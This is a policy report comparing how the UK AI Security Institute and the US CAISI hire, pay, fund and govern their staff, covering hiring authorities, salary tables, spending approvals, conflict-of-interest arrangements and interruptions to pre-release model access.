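In a personnel exchange, the specialist keeps an outside employer. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, a nonprofit organisation or a federally funded research centre can lend someone to an agency. The person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended once, by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the lender for at least 12 months.

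The main attraction of borrowing staff is that the government may pay nothing for them. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays, and a philanthropic foundation can cover the lender's costs. This could help a unit that pays well below market rates, but it also means that a donor with views about AI could fund government AI work. Borrowed staff are generally subject to federal conflict-of-interest rules. They can lead projects but cannot supervise federal employees.

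The Act excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations, so CAISI could not use an exchange to borrow a researcher from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Institute for Law & AI names Redwood Research and METR, two nonprofits that study AI safety and test models, as likely to be eligible. Exchanges can take up to a year to arrange. An agency cannot certify a new lending organization until it has a particular person in mind, though other agencies can then rely on the same certification. Either side can end the loan at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the lending organization.

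An agency can also appoint outside experts and consultants, including people from companies, and may renew intermittent appointments indefinitely. But these appointees cannot do the work of regular employees or fill staff shortages, so this is a poor way to build a permanent testing team.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has the most generous hiring authority. Section 4092 of title 10 of the US Code lets its director appoint scientists and engineers without regard to the ordinary civil service appointment rules. The Office of Personnel Management does not have to find a shortage of candidates first. Terms last up to four years, and the director can extend them by up to two years. Congress capped the number of people DARPA can hire this way at 140.

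| Route | Legal basis | Duration | Cap on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | 5 U.S.C. 3304(b)(3) | Permanent or fixed-term | None in the section |
| Schedule A | OPM regulations, 5 CFR 213.3102 | From 30 days to several years, depending on the category | Varies by category |
| Personnel exchange | Intergovernmental Personnel Act, 5 U.S.C. 3371 onwards | Two years, plus up to two | No general cap |
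| DARPA appointments | 10 U.S.C. 4092 | Four years, plus up to two | 140 posts |

A department cannot easily take away DARPA's hiring authority, because Congress wrote it into law for that agency. Schedule A is more flexible, but OPM controls its categories. None of these routes guarantees a long career.

### Hired quickly, dismissed quickly

NIST opened a vacancy for a supervisory AI specialist on 16 January 2025, with a closing date of 22 January. The federal hiring freeze began on 20 January. Direct-hire authority gave no exemption from the freeze, because it changes how an agency chooses among applicants and the agency still needs permission to fill the job.

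A system of planned hiring has replaced the freeze. OPM's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* tells agencies to reserve posts and money for technology staff, among others, which could help a unit like CAISI. But a unit that discovers in March that it needs three more biologists may have to wait for a quarterly update to the plan, even if it could choose them in a week. In July 2026 OPM also proposed to add annual staffing plans to its regulations.

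In early 2025 agencies also dismissed large numbers of probationary employees, and NIST was among the agencies that lost staff. Most probationary employees are in their first year or two in a job, and they have fewer rights of appeal than other civil servants. A new unit that has recruited quickly will have a high proportion of them, so dismissing them can damage it more than an older laboratory of the same size.

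The terms have since become tougher. Under CAISI's 2026 notices, new staff may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which NIST will dismiss them unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The decision can depend on the agency's needs and goals as well as the person's performance. An excellent researcher could therefore lose the job because priorities had changed or because nobody signed the certificate in time. A candidate who also had an offer from a company would have to accept that risk as well as a probable pay cut to join CAISI.

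By the end of September 2026 CAISI had stopped advertising for staff. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, from cyber to partnerships, and describes each as "not hiring at this time". (The extra "S" follows a presidential order that month to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", described in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) The page gives no reason, so the teams may have filled their posts, run out of money or lacked permission to hire. NIST's direct-hire authority was of little use to the unit while it was not hiring.

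Routes other than federal employment may be easier to keep open. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits alongside federal jobs. The September 2026 page still points researchers to a fellowship programme run through the National Academies, which takes applications twice a year. Guest researchers and fellows can add expertise, but a unit that relied on them would have less control over how long they stayed.

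### Plans for faster hiring

In 2025, the Institute for Law & AI proposed ways for the government to bring in outside experts within days of an AI-related emergency. The institute argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries, and that the most current knowledge is outside government.

Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together regularly. In a crisis they would join the government for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would serve as special government employees, a status for people who work for the government only part of the year and face lighter conflict-of-interest restrictions. That would make it easier to recruit people who hold company shares, but it also creates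 a risk that a reservist might investigate a failure at the company they would soon return to.

The institute suggests NIST as one possible home for the corps, along with the White House and the energy and homeland security departments. It also makes five smaller proposals:

- Agencies would list the AI security experts they already employ.
- They would add crisis clauses to existing contracts and keep some experts on retainer.
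- Congress or OPM would create a hiring authority for AI emergencies, or Congress would open personnel exchanges to companies.
- Agencies would speed up clearances, including by making more use of interim ones.
- They would employ recruiters who understand the technical work.

None of these proposals has legal force of its own. Agencies could draw up the lists and change future contracts without new legislation, and OPM could create a Schedule A category. Opening exchanges to companies would take an act of Congress, because the current limit is in the statute. The reserve corps would need substantial money and political support, but the institute thinks it is the only one of the six proposals that might close the gap by itself.

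In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a programme intended to bring about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, into federal agencies for two-year terms. It could give agencies more engineers for everyday work, but it would do less for a unit like CAISI. CAISI's band V jobs call for people who have already led technical teams, and a two-year term leaves little time to train someone for that.

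## Paying specialists above the normal scales

AISI pays its most senior engineers £145,000 a year, about half of it as an allowance on top of base salary. CAISI pays up to $197,200 and has no comparable allowance, so its researchers earn about the same as other NIST scientists in the same pay bands. Starting salaries at the best-known AI companies are well above both.

### How AISI builds a salary

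The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a vacancy that closed on 19 July 2026, lists five pay levels:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
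| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

AISI pays the allowance monthly with salary and tells applicants they can spend it however they like, but it doesn't count towards their pension. The employer contributes 28.97% of base salary only, or about £21,600 a year at Level 7. If the whole £145,000 were base salary, the contribution would be about £42,000. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the extra £10,000 or more in allowance at Level 7 adds nothing to the pension.

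The totals have been slow to change. An earlier advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, gave a Level 4 base of £42,495 within the same total of £85,000 to £95,000. In what appears to be the latest version of the table, AISI has raised every base by another 2.5% and cut the allowances by the same amount in pounds. New recruits therefore get a slightly better pension but no more salary, though existing staff may fare differently.

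### What the digital pay framework allows

Most technical specialists in British government get much smaller supplements. The Government Digital and Data Pay Framework lets departments pay certain digital staff an allowance on top of their salaries, and an older Civil Service World report put the maximum at £10,000 a year. In March 2025, the government approved an updated version for all departments, to be funded by spending less on outside suppliers, according to the UK government's *Digital data and AI specialists*.

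The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* describes how the department applies the framework. The allowance has a maximum for each grade and level of skill, and is neither pensionable nor contractual. The Home Office's *What is the Recruitment Retention Allowance (RRA)?* gives figures for a similar payment. Assessors rate each specialist on six skills as baseline, practitioner, expert or "guru". Baseline staff get nothing, a junior business analyst rated as a practitioner gets £1,500, and a guru in the grade just below the senior civil service can get £13,700. The Home Office can normally reduce or remove the allowance with three months' notice.

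AISI says its research roles sit outside the framework because they need deep expertise in frontier AI. It can therefore ignore the framework's maximums and set pay through an unpublished process it calls internal benchmarking. AISI's allowances range from nearly twice to about five times the Home Office's largest allowance.

AISI does not state in its advertisements whether the department can withdraw the technical allowance. If the terms resemble the Home Office's, the allowance is the easiest part of the salary to cut, and it makes up almost half of what a Level 7 engineer earns.

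### Who approves high salaries

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for public spending, for any new appointment with total pay above £174,000 or a potential bonus above £25,000. Allowances count towards the £174,000, but an ordinary civil service pension does not.

Until July 2025, the threshold above which new salaries needed the Chief Secretary's approval was £150,000 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). The top salary at the AI Security Institute (AISI) was £5,000 below that, perhaps deliberately. In August 2025, AISI offered the usual £105,000 to £145,000 in *Research Director* (2025) but added that it would consider paying more. By then it could pay up to £29,000 above that range without asking the Chief Secretary.

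To pay above the threshold, a department needs the agreement of its Accounting Officer, its permanent secretary and the minister making the appointment. For senior civil service posts, it then sends the case to the Cabinet Office. The civil service's chief operating officer can approve some cases, and the Chief Secretary decides the rest. The Treasury tells departments to allow at least three weeks. A department that advertises an unapproved salary above the threshold can have its budget cut by up to five times the person's pay.

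A unit that expects to make several such appointments can ask for a delegation, which is similar to a class approval for pay. The Treasury normally limits the number or cost of the posts, sets an end date and expects salaries in line with the lower quartile of private-sector pay. Even the lower quartile at frontier AI companies is probably well above £174,000.

Secondments are a cheaper way around the limit, because the Treasury counts only what the public body reimburses. In the Treasury's example, a company employee on £250,000 joins a public body that repays the company £100,000, and the secondment needs no approval. AISI could use this to borrow someone it could not afford to employ, but the company would then pay most of the salary of a person who might have to test the company's models.

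### NIST's pay bands and the federal ceiling

NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) sets out the pay bands for the Washington area. Band IV covers two grades of the General Schedule and runs from $121,785 to $187,093. Band V covers the next grade and runs from $169,279 to $197,200. NIST can therefore offer one recruit to band IV up to $65,000 more than another without changing the grade of the job. Later raises depend on performance.

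These figures include locality pay, an addition for the cost of labour in each area, which is 33.94% in Washington. Where locality pay is 17.06%, the maximum salary in band IV is $163,514, according to another NIST chart.

Locality pay cannot lift a salary above $197,200, the 2026 rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a pay scale for senior political appointees. The US Department of Commerce's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) reach the same limit in Albany, New York. At NIST, supervisors and division chiefs in band V have a pay range that starts and ends at $197,200, so a division chief can earn no more than the best-paid researcher. Because of the ceiling, top staff also get no extra pay for working in expensive cities. In December 2025, when the limit was $195,200, NIST advertised a CAISI job in either Washington or San Francisco with the same salary range for both cities, ending at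 that limit.

Congress has allowed some exceptions. Under section 5377 of title 5 of the US Code, OPM can approve higher "critical pay" for a limited number of posts that require an extremely high level of expertise. DARPA's hiring law also lets its director pay more for a handful of designated posts. Pay for CAISI's 2026 vacancies stops at the ordinary ceiling, so CAISI does not seem to use critical pay for them.

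A separate pay system doesn't always mean higher pay. The US Department of Defense has one for cyber staff, but its *2025 CES Pay Rates Approval Memo* still bases rates on the General Schedule and locality percentages, with local market supplements.

### What a research engineer could earn elsewhere

These units recruit from industry in London and San Francisco, where vacancies at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offer a comparison. *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) was based in London, and *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026) in San Francisco. NIST's *AI TEVV Developer Job in Gaithersburg, MD* (2026) is an example of an ordinary government technical job. It is a permanent post outside CAISI, in a lower pay band.

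| Job | Date | Salary | In addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute engineer, London | July 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base |
| Anthropic engineer, London | March 2026 | £260,000–£630,000 | Equity and benefits |
| CAISI technical staff (NIST) | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | Federal benefits |
| NIST AI developer, Maryland | March 2026 | $57,736–$101,097 | Federal benefits |
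| Anthropic engineer, San Francisco | May 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | Equity and benefits |

In both countries the company's lowest salary is nearly 80% above the government unit's highest. As a rough estimate, a digital specialist in an ordinary British post would earn about £88,300 with AISI's highest July base pay and the Home Office's largest allowance, though actual pay varies by department.

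The two Anthropic jobs in the table involve building more capable models. Anthropic's alignment researchers do work closer to AISI's, and the pay gap for them is smaller, though still large. One undated London listing offers a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000, and another, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, offers £260,000 to £370,000. The San Francisco version of the job offered $315,000 to $340,000.

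Equity widens the gap by an amount that depends on the share price and on when employees can sell. AISI's pension contribution is more predictable, but £21,600 a year does little to offset a salary difference of more than £100,000.

The comparison with Anthropic's pay matters only for people who could get a job at either place. Anthropic warned applicants for alignment jobs in London that it was prioritising San Francisco and might not reply unless they were an unusually strong fit. Many of AISI's recruits may instead be choosing between AISI and a university or an ordinary software company, where the difference in pay would be smaller or might even favour AISI.

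### How much money matters

AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff on these salaries, so money doesn't decide every case. But testing the claim properly would require figures on how many people turn down its offers and why, which AISI doesn't publish.

AISI offers researchers several things that a company would find hard to match. They can test unreleased models from more than one developer, whereas a company researcher would not normally see a competitor's. They have plenty of computing power, direct contact with the Prime Minister's office and no product to sell, and they can publish and work with outside researchers. This is how AISI describes itself to applicants, so the account is bound to be flattering, but access to several companies' models is a real advantage.

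A short stay also makes the lower pay easier to accept. Someone who spends two years at AISI on its top salary earns at least £230,000 less than they would in the London scaling job, but a researcher who expects to return to industry may think the experience is worth it.

Known departures provide little evidence about pay. AISI now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, without giving reasons. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Someone who leaves that quickly probably knew the salary and accepted it, so pay is less likely to be the reason.

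Pay seems to matter most for senior researchers. They are the most likely to have offers from companies, and AISI's willingness to pay research directors more than £145,000 suggests that it had trouble attracting them at that salary. More junior people may gain enough from the experience to accept a larger percentage pay cut.

The other attractions also depend on what the government lets the unit do. By November 2026 the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Researchers who would accept lower pay in order to publish have less reason to work there. A higher salary might compensate some of them for losing that freedom.

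### Colleagues on the standard scale

AISI's allowances raise its engineers' pay above that of many officials who manage large parts of government. The UK government's *SCS Pay 2026-27 Practitioner Guide* (2026) sets pay for deputy directors, the lowest senior civil service grade, at £86,000 to £117,800. An AISI engineer at Level 6 earns at least £125,000 and may not manage anyone. The deputy director may have the better pension, since the 28.97% employer contribution would apply to the whole salary. At the top of the range that is about £34,100 a year, compared with £21,600 for the engineer.

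Resentment is likely to be stronger among people who do similar technical work. A programmer who builds secure cloud systems for another Cabinet Office team might reasonably ask why AISI pays £50,000 more for the same skill. AISI can answer that its systems must keep dangerous experiments with unreleased models contained. This is convincing for some jobs, but AISI's July vacancy was for a good software engineer who didn't have to be a security specialist, and many departments want to hire the same kind of person.

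The difference could also create a legal risk. The Equality Act 2010 gives men and women in the same employment a right to equal pay for equal work. A claim would require the programmer to identify a higher-paid AISI colleague of the opposite sex who does equal work. The department could defend the difference by proving a genuine reason for it other than sex, such as a shortage of the skill. A shortage would be a weaker defence if both jobs need the same skill. If the allowance went mostly to men, the department might also have to show that it was a proportionate way to recruit.

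AISI may also attract people from other government teams. The digital specialist on about £88,300 could gain more than £36,000 by moving to Level 6. That would leave a vacancy in another department, whose managers would have a good argument for offering the same allowance.

NIST has less of this trouble because CAISI uses the same pay bands as the rest of the agency. In April 2026, NIST's *Applied AI Technical Lead & Strategic Analyst* (2026) advertised a job outside CAISI for $121,785 to $187,093, exactly the range of band IV. A CAISI researcher in that band therefore has no pay advantage for colleagues to resent. But CAISI also can't outbid the rest of NIST or companies for staff.

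### Whether to extend the exception

The best argument for extending AISI's allowances to other units is that people with the same scarce skill work there too. A department that buys AI systems for hospitals or benefits offices also needs someone who can tell whether the systems work. Paying these specialists more could cost less than hiring consultants, and the government has already used savings on suppliers to fund its digital pay framework. The allowances would also give specialists a reason to stay in their own departments.

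The obvious argument against extending AISI's allowances across government is cost. Giving its smallest allowance to one in 20 of the public sector's nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals would cost about £126 million a year, nearly twice AISI's entire budget, before subtracting the allowances they already get. Departments would also find it hard to decide who qualified, since almost any software job can now include some AI. And if every department paid the allowance, AISI would lose its pay advantage over the rest of government and still pay far less than the companies.

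The Cabinet Office could pay the allowance to anyone in government who passes the same technical assessment and does comparable work. This limited extension makes more sense than keeping the allowance for one unit or offering it to everyone. It would be easier to defend in an equal-pay claim, and it would remove much of the incentive to move to AISI just for the money.

Civil Service World's *Civil servants to get 3.5% pay rise* reported that the Cabinet Office would not consider requests for capability-based pay in 2026-27, though it wanted ideas about paying for skills in future. The Cabinet Office hosts AISI, so it employs the best-known specialists who already have pay flexibility while refusing other departments a form of it.

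## Control over money, priorities and publication inside a department

In June 2023 the UK government gave the taskforce that later became AISI an outside chair, direct access to the Prime Minister, an initial £100 million and "delegated authority". The government press release setting out these terms, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, also promised Hogarth and the team the power to "make decisions at pace".

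Delegated authority normally means permission to commit money up to a set limit without asking anyone more senior. The government named no limit and said only that the team would have the same authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. How much authority the team was offered therefore depends on what the Taskforce could do.

### What the Vaccine Taskforce could decide

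The UK government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. Kate Bingham, an investor, led it from May and reported directly to the prime minister, according to Research Professional News' *Global funding and UK-based manufacturing should emerge stronger from the pandemic*. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham described her job as setting the strategy, building the team and letting it deliver the prime minister's priorities. The taskforce could make deals directly with vaccine companies, working through the civil service. But a committee of ministers made the large spending decisions, and officials in the business department made the smaller ones.

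Diplomat Magazine's *Westminster Reflections* describes how the UK Vaccine Taskforce got a contract approved. Maddy McTernan, a government lawyer, drew up the contract, with the doses, delivery dates and costs. Nick Elliott, the taskforce's director general, presented it to the most senior civil servant in the business department. The taskforce then put a business case to four ministers: the business secretary, the health secretary, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury and a Cabinet Office minister. Including the Chief Secretary, who oversees public spending, presumably avoided a separate round of approval. The taskforce still had to use the standard business case format, and Kate Bingham, who chaired the taskforce, thought the assumptions it required were too detailed and prescriptive.

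Ministers let the UK's Vaccine Taskforce negotiate but kept the decision to spend, and they set up a way to take that decision quickly. They also accepted an unusual amount of risk, because the taskforce had to pay for vaccines before anyone knew which would work. *Key features of the Vaccines Task Force* (2023), a personal note in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence, says the Treasury had to judge value for money differently, since every project might have failed. According to the note, it helped that an existing department hosted the taskforce, because the department could sort out IT, personnel and contracts quickly.

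Richard Sykes, chairman of the Royal Institution, independently reviewed the UK Vaccine Taskforce in December 2020 and noted "enormous progress" in securing 357 million doses. The UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* (2020) attributes much of the taskforce's success to a ring-fenced budget and a dedicated process for ministers to approve spending. It calls it "inconceivable" that the taskforce could have secured the vaccines it wanted without them. In February 2022 the National Audit Office judged the wider £8.3 billion vaccine programme good value for money and under budget so far, but warned about staff burnout (Markson, 2022, *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns*).

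These verdicts are weaker evidence for the approvals process than they look. The National Audit Office was judging the whole programme, including the vaccinations themselves. Several of the vaccines also worked, and the reviewers might have called the same process reckless if they had failed.

The government told Parliament that its review of the taskforce held lessons for everyday programmes as well as emergencies (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*). But the government does not seem to have kept the model for long, even for vaccines. *Mission Possible*, a policy report from October 2023, cites Bingham's complaint that a more insular approach, dominated by civil servants, had replaced the taskforce's.

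The AI taskforce copied the Vaccine Taskforce's outside chair, access to the Prime Minister and dedicated funding. The government's press release did not mention a panel of ministers to approve its spending, and Hogarth wrote three months later that the taskforce followed the same rules as the rest of government. It may still have had an informal way to get spending approved quickly, since the Prime Minister wanted it to succeed. But ministers who would make time to approve a vaccine contract in a pandemic are unlikely to do so for the spending of a unit that now has £66 million a year.

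### A computing purchase and a test report

Suppose AISI wants to spend £20 million on computing, about 30% of its annual funding. AISI's own approval process does not appear to be public. Under the rules that apply to all departments, the purchase would probably go through these stages:

| Stage | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | AISI's directors and researchers | Decide what AISI needs, and approve the cost only if it is within any limit the host has given them |
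| Procurement | The host department's commercial staff and lawyers | Delay the purchase, or send it back for changes |
| Departmental approval | The Accounting Officer | Approve or refuse; a minister can override a refusal in writing |
| Treasury approval | HM Treasury | Delay or refuse spending above the limit it has set for the department |
| Political approval | The responsible minister | Approve, refuse, or put other spending first |

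Delaying a contract can do as much damage as refusing it, because AISI tries to test models before their developers release them. If a computing contract arrives six months late, AISI may miss several releases.

There seems to be no public information on how much spending AISI's directors can approve themselves, how long large purchases take or whether anyone has turned one down, so it is hard to say how much freedom AISI has over money. It is also unclear whether AISI kept its old spending limits when it moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office.

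Ministers also decide the size of the budget. In November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not give AISI's share.

A test report costs little to publish, so the Treasury has no obvious role in the decision to publish. AISI's researchers write the report, but the developer may want to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's safety work, according to a transcript he posted (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne did not name the evaluator, which may not have been AISI. But the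 developers whose models AISI tests have the same reason to ask for cuts, and they can refuse AISI access to their next models.

Ministers and the host department could also hold back a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), because its staff are civil servants who answer to them. There seems to be no published rule about who must clear a report or how long they may take. AISI can sometimes publish embarrassing news quickly. Its *Incident Report* came out on 4 August 2026, a week after staff discovered a fault in their own testing.

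### Researchers and career officials

The Vaccine Taskforce divided its work fairly clearly. Outsiders knew how to develop and manufacture vaccines and had contacts across the industry, while officials dealt with contracts and approvals. AISI seems to work similarly, though the government has not published a full account. For AISI's class approval, for example, DSIT officials made the case and specialists ran the interviews.

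AISI cannot vet its own recruits, however urgently it needs them, and depends on officials elsewhere to do it. The host department is also legally responsible for AISI's contracts and presumably supplies the lawyers who check them. Those contracts may include agreements with developers about what AISI can do with an unreleased model, so a cautious lawyer could delay a test for reasons unrelated to the research.

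AISI's influence on policy has depended partly on one person. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so the person in charge of the technical work could also explain it to the Prime Minister. Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), but stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to a separate AI Taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course. If that person comes from outside AISI, the institute may find it harder to influence policy.

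The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that AISI's influence should have limits, because decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament. On this view, AISI's researchers should find out what a model can do and ministers should decide what to do about it. This is a good reason for ministers to control policy, but not for them to control which test results people see.

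### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic, whose models the taskforce wanted to test. When the government announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he had agreed to measures such as selling shares in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. It did not name the companies.

Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked for more information that September. Munby (2023), DSIT's permanent secretary, replied in October that she and Hogarth had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail and signed a joint statement. She would not publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered to meet Stowell to discuss it. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, which suggests some were still unfinished four months after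 Hogarth started.

At that point the public knew that an agreement existed and that the department was happy with it, but could not judge the safeguards without knowing which companies the agreement covered and what Hogarth had sold.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later published much more in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), which lists his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI as falling directly within the taskforce's work. Hogarth sold the first three. He also sold his shares in Faculty, which DSIT had not considered a conflict. The sale prices were based on the shares' value when he became chair, so he could not profit from later events. He kept the Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

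Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share confidential information with outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope. The agreement made allowance for his passive minority investments through a collective fund, so he could apparently keep some indirect interests.

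These are sensible rules, and the one on sale prices is stricter than telling someone to sell. But the register does not give sale dates or amounts, explain the Stability AI arrangement, or list any decisions Hogarth recused himself from. A reader in 2025 therefore had to trust the department that Hogarth was following the rules. DSIT may have had a fair reason for secrecy in 2023, since naming shares that someone is about to sell can affect their price, but that reason became much weaker once Hogarth had sold them.

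### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. Burnham read parts of the letter to a Commons committee the next day. AISI posted the letter online (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

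Burnham decided to make public the four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). He told the committee "I will make this letter public this afternoon", and his office announced that he had asked AISI to publish it. The government's website lists the Prime Minister's Office as the publisher.

AISI's warning reached the Prime Minister and then the public in about a day, which shows that AISI has excellent access. The episode is a much weaker test of independence, because the letter supported an announcement Burnham wanted to make. He had said in September that AI would top Britain's agenda for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before AISI wrote, and he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before raising the subject. A letter criticising the government's own AI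 policy would be a better test, but AISI does not appear to have published one.

One benefit of publishing the full text is that anyone can now check what AISI's directors claimed. Burnham told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, attributed those words to AISI's letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The passage he had just read out was more cautious, describing it as highly uncertain whether AI could do this at all.

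Burnham also gave AISI the tasks of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, offering companies independent evaluations of their models, and sharing its expertise with other countries. AISI may have suggested some of this work, but the Prime Minister announced it as government policy, so AISI would find it hard to put other research first.

### When AISI lost access to new models

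In 2023 the government said that AI companies had committed to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. In September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had made the new model, Mythos 5.1, available only to some American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to expand access as quickly as possible.

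On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarised the official explanation that the United States wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before its partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

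The companies launched more models that week, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Once a model is on general sale, AISI can presumably use it as any customer would, but any warning to the developer would then come after release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, so in Anthropic's case the interruption lasted at least a month.

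None of AISI's freedoms in Whitehall could have prevented this. It can hire a researcher without a competition and pay them £145,000, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand access to companies' models and relies on the developers' goodwill. In September goodwill wasn't enough, because the developers also had to consider their own government. Even if Parliament gave AISI a legal right to test models, as some MPs want, a company in California might still obey the US government first.

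A more independent AISI might have done no better. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the US reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening its position on international safety work, but the White House and the companies did not immediately comment. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) called it "a big win for the UK". If British ministers or diplomats helped to change the decision, AISI benefited from being part of the government. A university institute would have had a harder time getting the Prime Minister to take up its case.

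If the White House asks for the same thing again, how long AISI waits will depend on how quickly American officials finish their own tests. CAISI would be an obvious choice to run them, but it had stopped advertising for staff by the end of September.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British companies that test AI systems, and do more research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI can already offer Inspect, its free software for testing models, which several other national institutes use. But supporting a British testing industry would go beyond AISI's current remit, so ministers would have to agree first. It would also take up the time of AISI's technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching.

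## Setting up a separate legal body

AISI and CAISI cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in their own name. A government can change this by creating a separate body, either through legislation or by registering a state-owned company. The new body employs its own staff and has its own board, and it can set its own recruitment rules and pay scales within limits set by the government.

Those limits can be tight. Ministers usually still fund a separate body and choose its chair, and a finance ministry can apply its pay controls to the body much as it does to a department. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) both fund risky research, and their governments gave them unusual freedom in different ways.

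| | AISI | ARIA | SPRIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Team in the Cabinet Office | Statutory body | Limited company owned by the federal government |
| Employer | Cabinet Office | ARIA | SPRIND |
| Pay | Host department, within Treasury limits | ARIA, with up to 24 roles outside the Treasury's senior pay approvals | The company, under federal rules that a 2023 law relaxed |
| Board | None with legal authority of its own | Non-executive majority | Supervisory board |
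| Money | Part of the host's budget | Grants from the responsible minister | Federal budget |
| Ministerial direction | On any subject | By law, only on national security | Through ownership and supervision |
| Abolition | A government decision | Regulations from February 2032, or a new act at any time | A decision by its owner |

### How ARIA got its freedom

ARIA funds research that is likely to fail but could matter a great deal if it works, an approach it takes from DARPA in the United States. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) requires a majority of ARIA's board to be non-executives. The chair appoints the executive members, who are ARIA's own employees, and the minister can refuse consent to these appointments only on national security grounds.

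ARIA's staff are not civil servants, so ARIA doesn't need the Civil Service Commission's permission to hire a scientist without a competition. The two-year limit on most British appointments by exception doesn't apply to its staff. If AISI had the same status, it would no longer need its class approval.

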